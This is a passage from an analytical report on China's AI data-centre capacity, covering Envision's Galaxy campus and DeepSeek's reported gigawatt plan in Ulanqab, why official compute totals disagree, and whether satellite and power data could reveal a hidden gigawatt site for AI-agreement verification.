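| IT power | Ascend 910Cs at 1.55 kW | Ascend 950DTs at 1.78 kW | Smaller chips at 0.8 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 MW | 77,000 | 67,000 | 150,000 |
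| 800 MW | 516,000 | 449,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,429–1,667 MW (2 GW of facility power) | 922,000–1,075,000 | 803,000–937,000 | 1.8–2.1 million |

A million chips could therefore describe the 800 MW campus with small chips or the 2 GW plan with large ones. Envision's figure of a million petaflops, or exactly one petaflop per chip, slightly favours large ones. Epoch AI rates the 950DT at about half an H100, which is also about one petaflop in 8-bit calculations (0.5 × 1,979 trillion operations a second). Envision may have multiplied the specification of a chip like the 950DT by a million. Either way, such a round figure looks like a specification for a future building, and nobody could have measured it at a site with 120 MW.

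The "world's largest" claim is wrong if size is measured by electrical power. Bayin, in the same city, has an estimated 221 MW of IT power, and Amazon's New Carlisle campus and Colossus 2 each have more than a gigawatt. The claim also changed as outlets repeated it. Envision's release refers to capacity "within a single structure", while China Daily's regional page says "single-site" and Global Times describes an industrial park. The largest single building isn't necessarily part of the largest campus or park. Galaxy's isn't the largest building yet either, since Microsoft's Fairwater site was running an estimated 369 MW in July.

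### Checking Galaxy again in 2027

Galaxy is a good site to follow in satellite images because it has a clear landmark. Tan and colleagues say Envision's wind-turbine blade factory is just across the road, with finished blades stacked in the yard. The blades are tens of metres long, so they should be easy to recognise in a sharp image, and few other data centres in Ulanqab will have them next door. Without this landmark, an analyst could easily confuse Galaxy with VNET's Bayin campus, because Data Center Map places Galaxy in the Chahar high-tech zone but gives two possible industrial parks, one of them called Bayin.

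A satellite image would show how many of the other phases have walls, roofs and cooling equipment. To finish on time, Envision has to deliver another 680 MW in the roughly 16 months after August 2026. That is about 42 MW a month, compared with about 10 MW a month for the first phase. A fourfold increase is possible because builders can work on several phases at once and Envision has customers for all of them, but the schedule leaves little room for delay.

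It is also uncertain how much of the first 120 MW is in use. "Delivered" normally means that the landlord has handed over the halls, and the tenants then install their servers. Tan and colleagues saw a new power system working in one 5 MW hall, which is 4% of the phase, so at least a small part of the site had electricity in September. Local electricity statistics for the second half of 2026 may not help much, because even a full 120 MW phase would raise the electricity use of the city's data centres by only about a tenth.

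Envision had very likely delivered about 120 MW at Galaxy by September, because the company's figure, a visit and the continuing construction are all consistent with that. Reports that a 2 GW campus is in service are wrong. The 800 MW plan is credible because it has tenants and builders, though some of it will probably open after 2027. The evidence for the further expansion to 2 GW is much weaker because it comes only from Envision.

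### DeepSeek's job advertisements

DeepSeek's plan attracted attention months before Bloomberg reported it. In April 2026, DeepSeek advertised jobs in Ulanqab for the first time, according to Huxiu. It was looking for a senior delivery manager and a senior operations engineer for data centres, at 10,000 to 30,000 yuan a month. CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* (2026) concluded from the advertisements that DeepSeek planned to build a data centre there.

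The evidence didn't fully support that conclusion, because a company that rents a lot of space also needs people to check the halls, install servers and keep them running. Huxiu thinks DeepSeek was already using other companies' halls in the city by then.

The city government encouraged the speculation. Its website described DeepSeek's arrival with the same verb, 落地, that 钛媒体 later used for Z.ai. In May the website cited the job advertisement, and the city's big-data office listed DeepSeek with Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu as companies with model-training projects there. Because the website partly repeats the advertisement, the two are not fully independent sources. The office's list is better evidence that DeepSeek had some kind of business in Ulanqab, but it doesn't show how large that business was.

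At the end of July, Bloomberg's sources put the size at 1 GW and gave a target of late 2027 or early 2028 for the first part. 凤凰网科技 also mentions two documents that seem to support the story.

One document is a third party's list of projects approved by the local government, which shows that more than ten companies have plans in Ulanqab. 凤凰网科技 presents the list as evidence of a building boom in the city and doesn't mention DeepSeek being on it. The other is a new DeepSeek job advertisement, from July, for someone to help build a gigawatt-scale data-centre campus. This is the best evidence for the gigawatt figure, because DeepSeek wrote it. But the job could be in Hangzhou, Beijing or Inner Mongolia, and the advertisement doesn't place the campus in Ulanqab. The April advertisements do connect DeepSeek to Ulanqab but don't mention a gigawatt, so the claim that the gigawatt campus is there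 rests only on the unnamed sources.

### A plan becomes a building site

A week later, China Daily reported that DeepSeek and the local authorities had talked but not committed. Bloomberg could still be right, because a company can plan a site before it signs anything. China Daily's report is useful partly because it goes against the interests of a state newspaper, which would normally be glad to announce such an investment.

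Another state outlet, the Japanese edition of People's Daily Online (人民網日本語版), opens its renewable energy article *AIの未来を照らす中国西部の風力・太陽エネルギー* (2026) by saying that DeepSeek had just raised 50 billion yuan in June and promptly put the money into a small city in Inner Mongolia. This reads as though DeepSeek had already made the investment that China Daily's sources said it hadn't committed to.

The sum is also too small to build and equip a full gigawatt. At the exchange rates in other reports from that summer, 50 billion yuan is about $7.4 billion. Tan and colleagues say Galaxy's first phase cost a fifth as much as an American equivalent, and a fifth of Epoch AI's standard construction cost would be $2.4 billion per gigawatt. At that price, DeepSeek could pay for a gigawatt of buildings and have about $5 billion left, enough at Epoch AI's rate for servers and networks using about 190 MW. It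 could stretch the money by renting, and Chinese chips may be cheaper, but it would probably have to raise much more to fill the site.

By September the wording had changed, and TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) and Outlook Business both refer to a data centre that DeepSeek "is building". Construction may have begun during August, but it is at least as likely that a writer shortened "planning to build", because neither article mentions cleared land, a contractor or an address. TechNode warns that the timing and scale are still only reported plans.

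The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* is clearer about what remains unconfirmed. DeepSeek had not acknowledged the project, and nobody had disclosed whether it had signed a contract for the chips. The article also says the number and type of chips were unknown, so it probably appeared before the September reports that gave both.

### The order for 160,000 chips

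Those reports put the order at at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, enough for only part of the site. The trade publication 电脑商情在线 keeps "at least" in the text of *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026) but drops it from the headline, so 160,000 looks like the size of the whole project.

The order would need a little over a quarter of a gigawatt (own calculation):

- IT power: 160,000 × 1.78 kW = 285 MW
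- facility power: 285 × 1.2 = 342 MW, or 285 × 1.4 = 399 MW
- 950DTs needed for 1 GW of facility power: 714 MW ÷ 1.78 kW = 401,000, or 833 MW ÷ 1.78 kW = 468,000
- computing power: 160,000 × 0.5 = about 80,000 H100e

The order would thus fill 34–40% of a site with a gigawatt of facility power. It would provide about as much computing power as Huawei's Horinger campus had in August, but use two thirds more electricity. The 1.78 kW figure is a projection for a building Huawei hasn't finished, and nobody has published measurements from a large 950DT site. If the true figure were 1.5 kW, the order would need 240 MW.

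Even this part of the plan depends on Huawei's factories. Outlook Business, citing Bloomberg, reports that memory shortages could limit Huawei to the low hundreds of thousands of 950DTs in 2026, and that delivering DeepSeek's order could take more than a year. 电脑商情在线 says the chip would not come out until the fourth quarter of 2026. If deliveries began then, the last chips would arrive in late 2027 or 2028. The first halls could open on schedule with only some of the 285 MW in use.

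DeepSeek wants these chips for inference, which means running finished models for users, and has no current plan to train models on them. A report that describes the order as China's answer to the American training sites therefore goes beyond what Bloomberg's sources said. The distinction also affects how the site could grow, because inference is much easier to spread over several rented halls than a single large training run is.

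### What should be visible by now

By Epoch AI's dates, the first two buildings at nearby Bayin took 15 and 19 months from land clearing to operation. At that pace, DeepSeek's builders would have to clear land between May and September 2026 to open the first building in December 2027, or between August and December 2026 to open it in March 2028. A new site in Ulanqab should therefore already be visible as bare ground, or become visible very soon. Envision's one-year pace would allow a slightly later start.

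Bare ground is hard to attribute to a particular company. The Chahar zone alone has 22 projects under way, so a new clearing is weak evidence of a DeepSeek project unless a land sale, a filing or a contractor's notice names the company or one of its subsidiaries.

DeepSeek could meet its date by renting instead of building. GDS agreed in June to build a gigawatt-scale campus in the city, and other landlords have large projects there. Galaxy is a less likely choice because two internet companies have already taken all four phases. Any halls DeepSeek rented from GDS would count towards both companies' gigawatts.

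DeepSeek very probably wants about a gigawatt of computing capacity. Its own advertisement describes a campus of that size, several people told Bloomberg about the plan, and China Daily's sources confirmed the talks in Ulanqab. DeepSeek already rents equipment in the city, so it will probably have something running there by early 2028, but a full gigawatt by then is unlikely. The reported order would supply at most 40% of the chips needed for a gigawatt, and DeepSeek hadn't publicly confirmed either the order or the site.

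## Why do headline totals for Chinese computing power disagree?

National totals disagree even more than accounts of single sites. Everlyn and colleagues found a fifteenfold spread in published estimates of China's data-centre capacity, and a gap that large can arise just because estimates count different things. Their own figures for existing, scheduled and announced capacity add up to about 74 GW (24 + 20 + 30), which is 16 times the 4.6 GW or so of IT power that China's AI chips could use, according to chip-supply estimates for early 2026. Both figures could be right, because the 74 GW includes everything companies have built or promised, while the 4.6 GW covers only AI chips that exist.

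### What each estimate counts

In the Rystad Energy consultancy's analysis *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030*, Selvaraju, Deng and colleagues put installed capacity at 32 GW at the end of 2025, a third more than the 24 GW that Everlyn and colleagues count nine months later. Both figures cover data centres of every kind, including empty space, but neither headline specifies whether the figure is IT or facility power. If Rystad's 32 GW is facility power, it equals 23 to 27 GW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, and the two figures could agree.

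BloombergNEF tracks "live IT capacity", which The Star defines as the capacity of computing equipment in active use, so empty halls don't count. Its forecast for electricity is a rise of 151% to 329 TWh by 2030. The International Energy Agency (IEA), as quoted in ABB's *Powering the AI era*, expects a rise of 175 TWh, or 170%, from 2024. The starting points follow from the percentages (own calculation):

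- BloombergNEF: 329 TWh ÷ 2.51 = 131 TWh a year, an average load of 15 GW
- IEA: 175 TWh ÷ 1.7 = 103 TWh in 2024, an average load of about 12 GW
- official statistics for internet data services: 49.4 TWh ÷ 4,344 hours = 11.4 GW in the first half of 2026

The official figure is slightly lower than the IEA's figure for 2024, even though it is the most recent and the category grew by 44% in a year. The official category therefore probably leaves out many data centres that the analysts include, such as those belonging to companies in other industries.

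| Estimate | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Everlyn and colleagues, September 2026 | Over 24 GW | All existing data centres, full or empty |
| The same, not yet built | About 20 GW with dates, 30 GW announced | Future projects |
| Selvaraju and colleagues, end of 2025 | 32 GW | All installed capacity, full or empty |
| BloombergNEF, about 2025 | 15 GW average load | Electricity used by all data centres |
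| IEA, 2024 | 12 GW average load | Electricity used by all data centres |
| Official statistics, early 2026 | 11.4 GW average load | Electricity used by internet data services |

None of these is a figure for AI alone.

### Standard racks

Chinese officials usually report the size of the industry in standard racks. There were 15.56 million in use in June 2026, according to CCTV News' *1556万架标准机架、智能算力规模全球第二 一批算力项目迎来新进展* (2026). Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025) gives 10.85 million for a year earlier, and CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), from a Chinese trade-promotion body, gives 13.73 million for the end of 2025. At the usual 2.5 kW each (own calculation):

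- June 2025: 10.85 million × 2.5 kW = 27.1 GW
- December 2025: 13.73 million × 2.5 kW = 34.3 GW
- June 2026: 15.56 million × 2.5 kW = 38.9 GW

The 2.5 kW is a convention that official documents often don't state. The Beijing municipal government's *名词解释*, a glossary of data-centre terms, defines a small "edge" data centre as having no more than 100 standard racks but doesn't give the power of a rack. Other figures suggest that 2.5 kW is about right. Electricity use in Ulanqab worked out at 2 to 3 kW per working rack, and Rystad's 32 GW comes to 2.3 kW per rack in the official count for the same date. But Rystad may have started from the official count, in which case its figure isn't an independent check. The 32 GW would then also be IT power, and the gap between it and Everlyn and colleagues' estimate would be a real disagreement.

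A total in standard racks is a poor guide to how much electricity data centres use. Dividing the official average load of 11.4 GW by 15.56 million racks gives only 0.73 kW per rack, including cooling.

Developers also use the term "standard rack" loosely. Blackridge Research's *Top 5 Data Center Projects in China 2026* lists a planned centre in Zhongwei, in the north-western region of Ningxia, with 1 GW of IT power and about 50,000 "standard racks". That is 20 kW per rack, so these must be physical cabinets. Counting them as 2.5 kW racks would give 125 MW, an eighth of the stated capacity.

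### One chip, many exaflops

Officials measure AI computing power in exaflops (EFLOPS). The figure depends heavily on precision, the number of bits a chip uses to represent each number. Calculations with fewer bits are simpler, so a chip can do more of them per second. Scientific simulations often need 64 bits, while AI models can usually work with 16 or 8, and sometimes 4.

The table shows the effect on Nvidia's ratings for one H100 and on the total for a cluster of 100,000 (own calculation). Counting the sparsity shortcut doubles the 16-bit and 8-bit speeds.

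| How the speed is counted | One H100, trillion operations a second | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 67 | 6.7 EFLOPS |
| 16-bit | 989 | 99 EFLOPS |
| 16-bit with sparsity | 1,979 | 198 EFLOPS |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 198 EFLOPS |
| 8-bit with sparsity | 3,958 | 396 EFLOPS |

The same machines can therefore be rated at 7 exaflops or nearly 400. The H100 has no 4-bit mode, but newer chips do, and using it doubles the figure again. *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代* (Yang, 2026) describes a 1,024-chip Huawei system that provides 1 exaflops at 8-bit precision and 2 exaflops at 4-bit.

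### The official exaflops

China's official total was 788 EFLOPS in June 2025. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives the precision as 16-bit, so the total equals about 0.8 million H100s (788 EFLOPS ÷ 989 trillion FLOPS per H100 ≈ 797,000). The official total has more than tripled since then.

| Date | Official AI total | Stated precision | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 EFLOPS | 16-bit | 0.80 million |
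| December 2025 | 1,590 EFLOPS | 16-bit | 1.61 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 EFLOPS | 16-bit | 2.21 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 EFLOPS | None | 2.62 million |

The December figure comes from *中国已建成智算规模约159万PFlops 位居全球第二* (Zhao, 2026), and the June 2026 figure from *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (Zhou and Tang, 2026). *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (Zhou and Zhao, 2026) gives the September 2026 figure and reports growth of 146% in a year, which implies about 1,054 EFLOPS in September 2025. That fits between the 16-bit totals before and after it, so the September 2026 figure is probably 16-bit too.

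The series mixes two official counts. The National Data Administration published the December total, and the industry ministry published the others. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that the head of a national data institute gave 2,400 EFLOPS for June 2026, 10% above the ministry's figure for the same date. He put growth since December at 50.9%, which matches the data administration's December total of 1,590 EFLOPS. Growth from that total to the ministry's June figure of 2,185 EFLOPS would be only 37%.

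Chip supply provides an independent check on the official total. ChinaTalk counts about 1.8 million H100 equivalents inside China, of which 460,000 were bought legally, 452,000 were smuggled and 904,000 came from Chinese makers. The official December total is about 11% lower, which is surprisingly close given how uncertain the smuggling estimate is. If the official total included the sparsity doubling, it would equal only 0.8 million H100s, less than half of ChinaTalk's count.

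The growth since then is harder to explain. From December to September, the official total rose by the equivalent of about a million H100s, while Epoch AI projects 880,000 H100 equivalents from Huawei for all of 2026. Other Chinese makers and imports may have supplied the rest. Officials may also have added existing sites to the count. Gao Wen, the director of a state laboratory, said in July that a live national database covered 70% of the country's computing resources (ITHome, *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%*, 2026). *直击2026中国算力大会* (Han, 2026), a report from the industry's annual conference, lists unclear inventories and slow monitoring among the industry's problems.

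### The claim of "6,000 times"

In April 2026 the South China Morning Post compared the ministry's latest total, 1,882 EFLOPS, with the combined computing power of China's machines on the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers. The Star reprinted the article as *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026). The 6,000-fold ratio implies that the Chinese machines on the list totalled about 0.31 EFLOPS (1,882 ÷ 6,000).

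The Top500 uses 64-bit arithmetic, so the comparison mixes different kinds of calculation. The original article acknowledges this and estimates that 1,882 EFLOPS would be roughly 120 to 230 EFLOPS by the Top500's standard, which lowers the ratio to between 380 and 730. Even that ratio is probably too high, because some AI chips common in China, such as Nvidia's H20, have very little 64-bit hardware.

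Much of the remaining gap comes from machines that nobody submitted to the Top500. Jack Dongarra, who co-founded the list, told the newspaper in 2023 that China had stopped submitting its most advanced systems. China's own list of its top 100 supercomputers totalled 1.406 EFLOPS in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *China releases Top 100 supercomputer list for 2024*. Using that total would have cut the headline ratio from 6,000 to about 1,300.

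Two months after the article, a single machine made the claim obsolete. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) announced a previously unlisted Chinese supercomputer that had achieved 2.198 EFLOPS. It was still first on TOP500's next list. The ratio changes as follows (own calculation):

- China's listed total with LineShine: 0.31 + 2.20 = 2.51 EFLOPS
- without adjusting for precision: 1,882 ÷ 2.51 = 750 times
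- with the newspaper's adjustment: 120 ÷ 2.51 = 48 times, or 230 ÷ 2.51 = 92 times

No single factor converts 64-bit exaflops into lower-precision exaflops, because the ratio varies between machines. Jon Peddie Research reports that LineShine's score in a test that allows lower precision is 3.6 times its 64-bit score, while the ratio is more than nine for American machines with AI-style chips.

The same method applied to the United States would lead to the absurd conclusion that xAI has a secret supercomputer programme. xAI's Colossus 2 has an estimated 1.475 million H100e, or about 1,460 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision. That is roughly 800 times the 1.8 EFLOPS of El Capitan, the fastest American supercomputer on the list.

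### The same capacity counted twice

ByteDance accounts for about a fifth of China's 24 GW of delivered capacity, or roughly 4.8 GW, and rents nearly all of it. Adding tenants' capacity to landlords' would therefore count almost 5 GW twice for ByteDance alone. Checking the accounts of listed landlords wouldn't be enough to remove the double counting, because Everlyn and colleagues estimate that GDS and VNET won barely a third of the orders from ByteDance and Alibaba since 2024. State telecoms companies own another third of national capacity and publish their own totals. Securities Times' *中国联通标准机架规模超过110万架 智算规模达到45EFLOPS* reports that China Unicom has more than 1.1 million standard racks, or about 2.8 GW, in cities that also report rack totals.

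Local totals overlap in the same way. Lian (2026) reports 125 EFLOPS for Hohhot, nearly all of it for AI. This should already be included in the 363 EFLOPS reported for Inner Mongolia in August.

Some local totals also seem to use a different measure. The city of Qingyang, in Gansu province, reports 306 EFLOPS and just over 110,000 standard racks, according to CCTV News. These can be tested against each other (own calculation):

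- power of the racks: 110,000 × 2.5 kW = 275 MW
- 910Cs needed for 306 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision: 309,000 H100e ÷ 0.76 = 407,000
- power of those chips: 407,000 × 1.55 kW = 631 MW

The chips would need more than twice the 275 MW that the racks provide, and they would make up 45% of all the 910Cs sold by March. If the 306 EFLOPS were an 8-bit figure, half as many chips would be enough, and they would need about 315 MW, which is much closer to what the racks provide.

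The regional shares also suggest that some local governments count computing power at a lower numerical precision than the ministry does. ITHome reports that western China had 32.6% of the national total in June. If that share was unchanged in September, the west had about 845 EFLOPS. Inner Mongolia and Qingyang alone would account for 669 EFLOPS, leaving 176 for the rest of the west, including the national hubs in Guizhou, Ningxia and the Chengdu–Chongqing area. A split that uneven is possible, but a difference in precision is an easier explanation.

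In contrast, the total for Jiangsu, a rich eastern province, looks too low. The Jiangsu provincial government's *Jiangsu’s Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) gives its AI computing power as 65.5 EFLOPS at the end of 2025. The ten eastern provinces and cities would have averaged about 89 EFLOPS then, if they had the same 55.9% share of the national total as in June 2026, and a leading province should not be below that average. Jiangsu may have used 32-bit arithmetic, which gives lower figures for the same chips. The Beijing municipal government's glossary specifies 32-bit arithmetic for calculating computing efficiency. Adding provincial totals could therefore combine three different precisions.

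### Cards, dies, servers and yuan

Hardware counts have similar problems. A headline figure of 10,000 units could mean 10,000 AI chips if the units are cards, which normally carry one chip each, 5,000 if they are 910C dies, at two per chip, or 80,000 if they are typical eight-chip servers.

The ministry counted 52 sites with more than 10,000 cards each by June 2026, according to CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots* (2026). Such a site could be quite small. Ten thousand H20s provide the computing power of about 1,500 H100e and need 8 MW of IT power, while 10,000 Blackwells provide 25,000 H100e and need 21 MW. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) describes a Chinese "supercluster" with 100,000 cards. At 0.8 to 1.55 kW per card, it would use 80 to 155 MW, well short of a gigawatt.

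Systems with the same product name can also contain different numbers of chips. Huawei's Atlas 950 is designed to connect up to 8,192 chips, but the machine that Yang saw at the Shanghai AI conference in July had 1,024. A report that Huawei has sold ten such systems could mean about 10,000 chips or about 82,000.

Investment totals are a poor guide to capacity here, as they were for Alibaba's extension in Ulanqab. The planned investment in the Zhongwei project is 24.5 billion yuan (about $3.6 billion) for 1 GW of IT power, less than a tenth of Epoch AI's standard cost for that capacity, which includes servers.

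### Are the data centres empty?

According to the ministry, 71.4% of China's racks were in use in June 2026. The other 28.6% were empty, equivalent to about 11 GW at 2.5 kW each. That is more than twice the estimated 4.6 GW of IT power that all of China's AI chips could use.

Policy helped to cause the surplus. Tao describes a central government strategy of building somewhat ahead of demand, with local subsidies, and more than 30 cities developing AI computing centres. Beijing has also tried to limit the surplus. A 2024 national plan, *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, set a target of 60% rack use by the end of 2025. Cities with rack use below 50% in data centres open for at least a year were, in principle, not to plan new large ones. BloombergNEF still sees a risk of overcapacity.

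There is also good evidence of a shortage, though some of it comes from people with something to sell. A senior executive at Moore Threads, a Chinese chip designer, told Yang that computing power was in short supply. Spending by Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu is more convincing. Everlyn and colleagues report that the three companies together invested $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than double the amount a year earlier, and that all three spent more cash than their businesses brought in. Companies don't usually spend this heavily when they have plenty of spare computing power.

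ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies also use roughly a million H100e in foreign data centres, more than a third of all the computing power available to them. This is weaker evidence of a shortage of buildings, because export controls would give the companies a reason to rent abroad even if every data hall in China were empty.

Vacancy and shortage can exist together because old, empty space is often unsuitable for AI. Everlyn and colleagues explain that Chinese companies built much of the industry for "retail" customers, who rent a few racks at a time. A modern AI rack drawing 100 kW uses as much power as 40 standard racks and usually needs liquid cooling. An operator can sometimes rebuild an old hall, but AI companies couldn't use all 11 GW of empty racks. A suitable hall may also stand empty because its tenant can't get chips.

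The rack-use rate doesn't distinguish between these cases. The Beijing glossary defines it as the number of racks in use divided by the total number of racks, so a rack with one old server counts the same as a full one. Remoteness also doesn't reliably predict vacancy. *《2026综合算力全景分析》发布* (Han, 2026) reports that rack use is relatively high in Qinghai and Xinjiang, two of the most remote regions.

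Electricity use roughly indicates whether vacancy is getting worse. The number of standard racks grew by 43% in the year to June 2026, and the electricity used by internet data services grew by 44%. Average load per rack therefore stayed at about 0.73 kW (7.9 GW ÷ 10.85 million, then 11.4 GW ÷ 15.56 million). If most of the new racks had been empty, that average should have fallen. The national figures show no sign that China's new data centres are mainly idle, although power-hungry AI servers in some of the new halls could have made up for empty racks in others.

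## Could a gigawatt site in China go unnoticed?

A single site running a gigawatt of AI servers in China would be very hard to hide for more than a year or two, but the same capacity spread over a dozen or more smaller sites would be much easier to miss. Public databases don't show where most of China's AI chips are, though they probably haven't missed a gigawatt campus.

### Why a gigawatt campus is hard to hide

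Stargate Abilene, which is designed for 1.2 GW, shows how visible a gigawatt site can be. Epoch AI reports that the site covers 3.5 square kilometres, that about 3,000 people were working there in July 2025, and that construction takes around two years. A free Sentinel-2 image would show an area that size as about 35,000 pixels of 100 m² each. Thousands of workers from many companies also post photographs and talk to journalists. Epoch AI concludes that a project of this size is substantially harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project was.

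AI servers are also packed so densely that, according to Epoch AI, their cooling equipment must stand outdoors. A site with a gigawatt of IT power could have about 600 chillers outside.

Power lines are another sign. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, notes that even free satellite images show the lines to aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which need comparable power. It also says that buried lines are unlikely to supply any large data centre today.

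Everlyn and colleagues say Chinese builders routinely deliver 100 MW facilities in under 12 months, which leaves less time for someone to notice the construction. But a gigawatt campus is ten times that size, and it stays visible after construction ends.

Most Chinese developers also don't want to hide their sites, because they want tenants and local governments want investment. A company with smuggled Nvidia chips has a good reason for secrecy, but it needs to hide only the chips, not the building.

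### What Epoch AI's search found

Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre hubs and found nothing much larger than Horinger, which has 170 MW of IT power. A site with a gigawatt of facility power would have at least 714 MW of IT power, more than four times Horinger's. They are unlikely to have overlooked a running site of that size in a hub they searched.

The search is weaker evidence about the rest of the country. Cottier and Bye don't list the areas they covered or the candidates they rejected, and Epoch AI usually begins with a news report or another lead. Even in the United States, it discovered large Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio.

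They were also comparing AI computing capacity, so their search doesn't rule out a gigawatt site whose buildings are finished but mostly empty. Z.ai's reported centre could be such a site.

### How much the public databases miss

Epoch AI's database covers an estimated 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Coverage was about 15% in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By August 2026 the database had 75 sites.

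The 46% is a share of computing power, not the chance that Epoch AI knows about any particular site. Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, so the missing computing power should be mainly at smaller and older sites. Epoch AI warns that the many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount.

Coverage of China is probably much lower. The four Chinese sites that Epoch AI has studied most closely account for about a sixth of the country's AI computing power (own calculation, assuming Wuhu is the same size as Horinger):

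- computing power: 108,000 at Bayin + 81,000 at Horinger + 81,000 at Wuhu + 32,000 at Zhangbei = 302,000 H100e
- share of ChinaTalk's national estimate: 302,000 ÷ 1.8 million = 17%
- IT power: 221 + 170 + 170 + 169 = 730 MW
- left over from the 4.6 GW that China's chips could use: about 3.9 GW

China's industry ministry counts 52 sites with more than 10,000 AI cards each. If these include the four above and the other 48 share the remaining 3.9 GW equally, each of the 48 would have about 81 MW. The remaining chips could therefore all be at sites far smaller than a gigawatt, although 3.9 GW is in principle enough for several hidden gigawatt sites.

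Ownership records don't rule out an unnoticed gigawatt site either. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI agreements, uses Epoch AI's data on 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. The data link 15.7 million chips to specific companies and another 1.12 million to China without naming a company. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for worldwide. A gigawatt site would need about half that number if it used Huawei's Ascend 910C chips.

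### Heim and Pilz's objection

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI computing power, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking its spread. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their argument, it is difficult to tell the number of chips, the type of chip or the power consumption from an image.

Later work partly addresses the point about power. Epoch AI's cooling model estimates capacity accurately enough to tell a 200 MW site from a gigawatt one. But an image of a turning fan can't show how many megawatts the servers are using.

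The objection about chips still stands. Even at Horinger, where the chip type is fairly certain, the upper estimate of computing power is almost four times the lower one. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that images can't show chips, but defends using them to check construction and make broad estimates of capacity. That defence is reasonable, but most of Heim and Pilz's argument still holds.

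### Ways to hide a large total

A gigawatt of data-centre capacity is easiest to miss when the servers are spread across several sites and the search is for a single campus. Eight sites with 90 MW of IT power each would together match the IT power of one site with a gigawatt of facility power. If they were far apart, Epoch AI's database would list them separately, even if a network linked them.

Such sites can work together. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers a training run split between 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each. Even if this cost 30% more than using one site, a government could easily afford it. Answering users' questions is easier to spread across sites, because each one can work mostly on its own.

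AI servers can also go into ordinary data centres, where China has about 11 GW of empty racks. The newest servers need liquid cooling, but some H100 servers are air-cooled, so a company could put those in an older hall without changing much outside. An analyst might still notice extra cooling units, as Epoch AI did when Huawei added cooling towers to one of its Horinger buildings.

National electricity statistics probably wouldn't reveal an extra gigawatt of data-centre capacity. That capacity would use 0.6 to 0.8 GW on average, about a fifth of the growth in the average load of China's internet data services in the year to June 2026 (about 3.5 GW). The extra load would be obvious in Ulanqab, where all the data centres together averaged 0.92 GW.

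Hidden cooling is a bigger problem in China than in the United States because Chinese substations are often indoors. If a building also conceals its cooling, as Amazon's do, only its generators might be visible. A gigawatt would still be hard to hide this way, because it would take about nine buildings with 50,000 Ascend 910Cs in each.

More unusual hiding places, such as the seabed, are less plausible at this scale. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) conclude in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that a state would find it easier to use a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building. China's new underwater data centre near Shanghai was running at 2.3 MW in May 2026, about 0.2% of a gigawatt.

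Finally, the servers may be abroad. Everlyn and colleagues project that Chinese technology companies' overseas leases will double between 2026 and 2029 to nearly 4 GW, which implies about 2 GW now. These figures exclude hundreds of thousands of chips rented from Western cloud companies. A Chinese company could therefore truthfully claim a gigawatt of computing power with very little of it in China, and a search within China would not find the rest.

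### Empty buildings that look full

In China in 2026, analysts are more likely to mistake an empty campus for a full one than to miss a full one, because chips are scarce and developers may install all the cooling before the first tenant arrives.

Even careful analysts mistake idle buildings for running ones, as Epoch AI did at Horinger. An analyst with a single image of a less familiar site could easily make a larger error. Neighbouring equipment can add to the error, because a substation beside a data hall may supply a factory.

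SatVu says its thermal images show whether new phases of a site are ramping up as expected, which is the information missing for Bayin and Galaxy. If a building were cold on a winter night, that would be strong evidence against a claim that it was full of working servers. Warmth would be weaker evidence for the claim, because a hall with a tenth of its servers also gives off heat.

### Who owns the chips and what they are doing

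Satellite images can show a building's size but not who leases it, because one tenant can replace another without changing anything outside, and several can share one hall. Epoch AI says that even a perfect analysis of a data centre sometimes leaves it unsure who uses the site and how much of it they use, because contracts between AI developers and their landlords are often secret.

Chinese companies disclose even less. ByteDance, the largest tenant, is private and doesn't file an annual report in the US, and several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange. SemiAnalysis's database lists the tenants of individual buildings, but only subscribers can see it.

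Not knowing who owns a site also makes its computing power uncertain. At Bayin, a different owner might have installed H20s instead of 910Cs, which would more than halve the estimated computing power without changing the cooling equipment or the electricity bill.

Finding out what the chips are doing is even harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives an example in which training uses 40% of a chip's capacity and answering questions uses 20%. An operator could disguise training by running it at 20%, though training would then take twice as long. This might fool inspectors even if they had instruments attached to the chips.

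### Could these methods verify an AI agreement?

Researchers have proposed using satellites and electricity records to check whether countries keep to an agreement limiting AI development. This is harder than checking a company's claim, because a government that broke the agreement would try to hide it.

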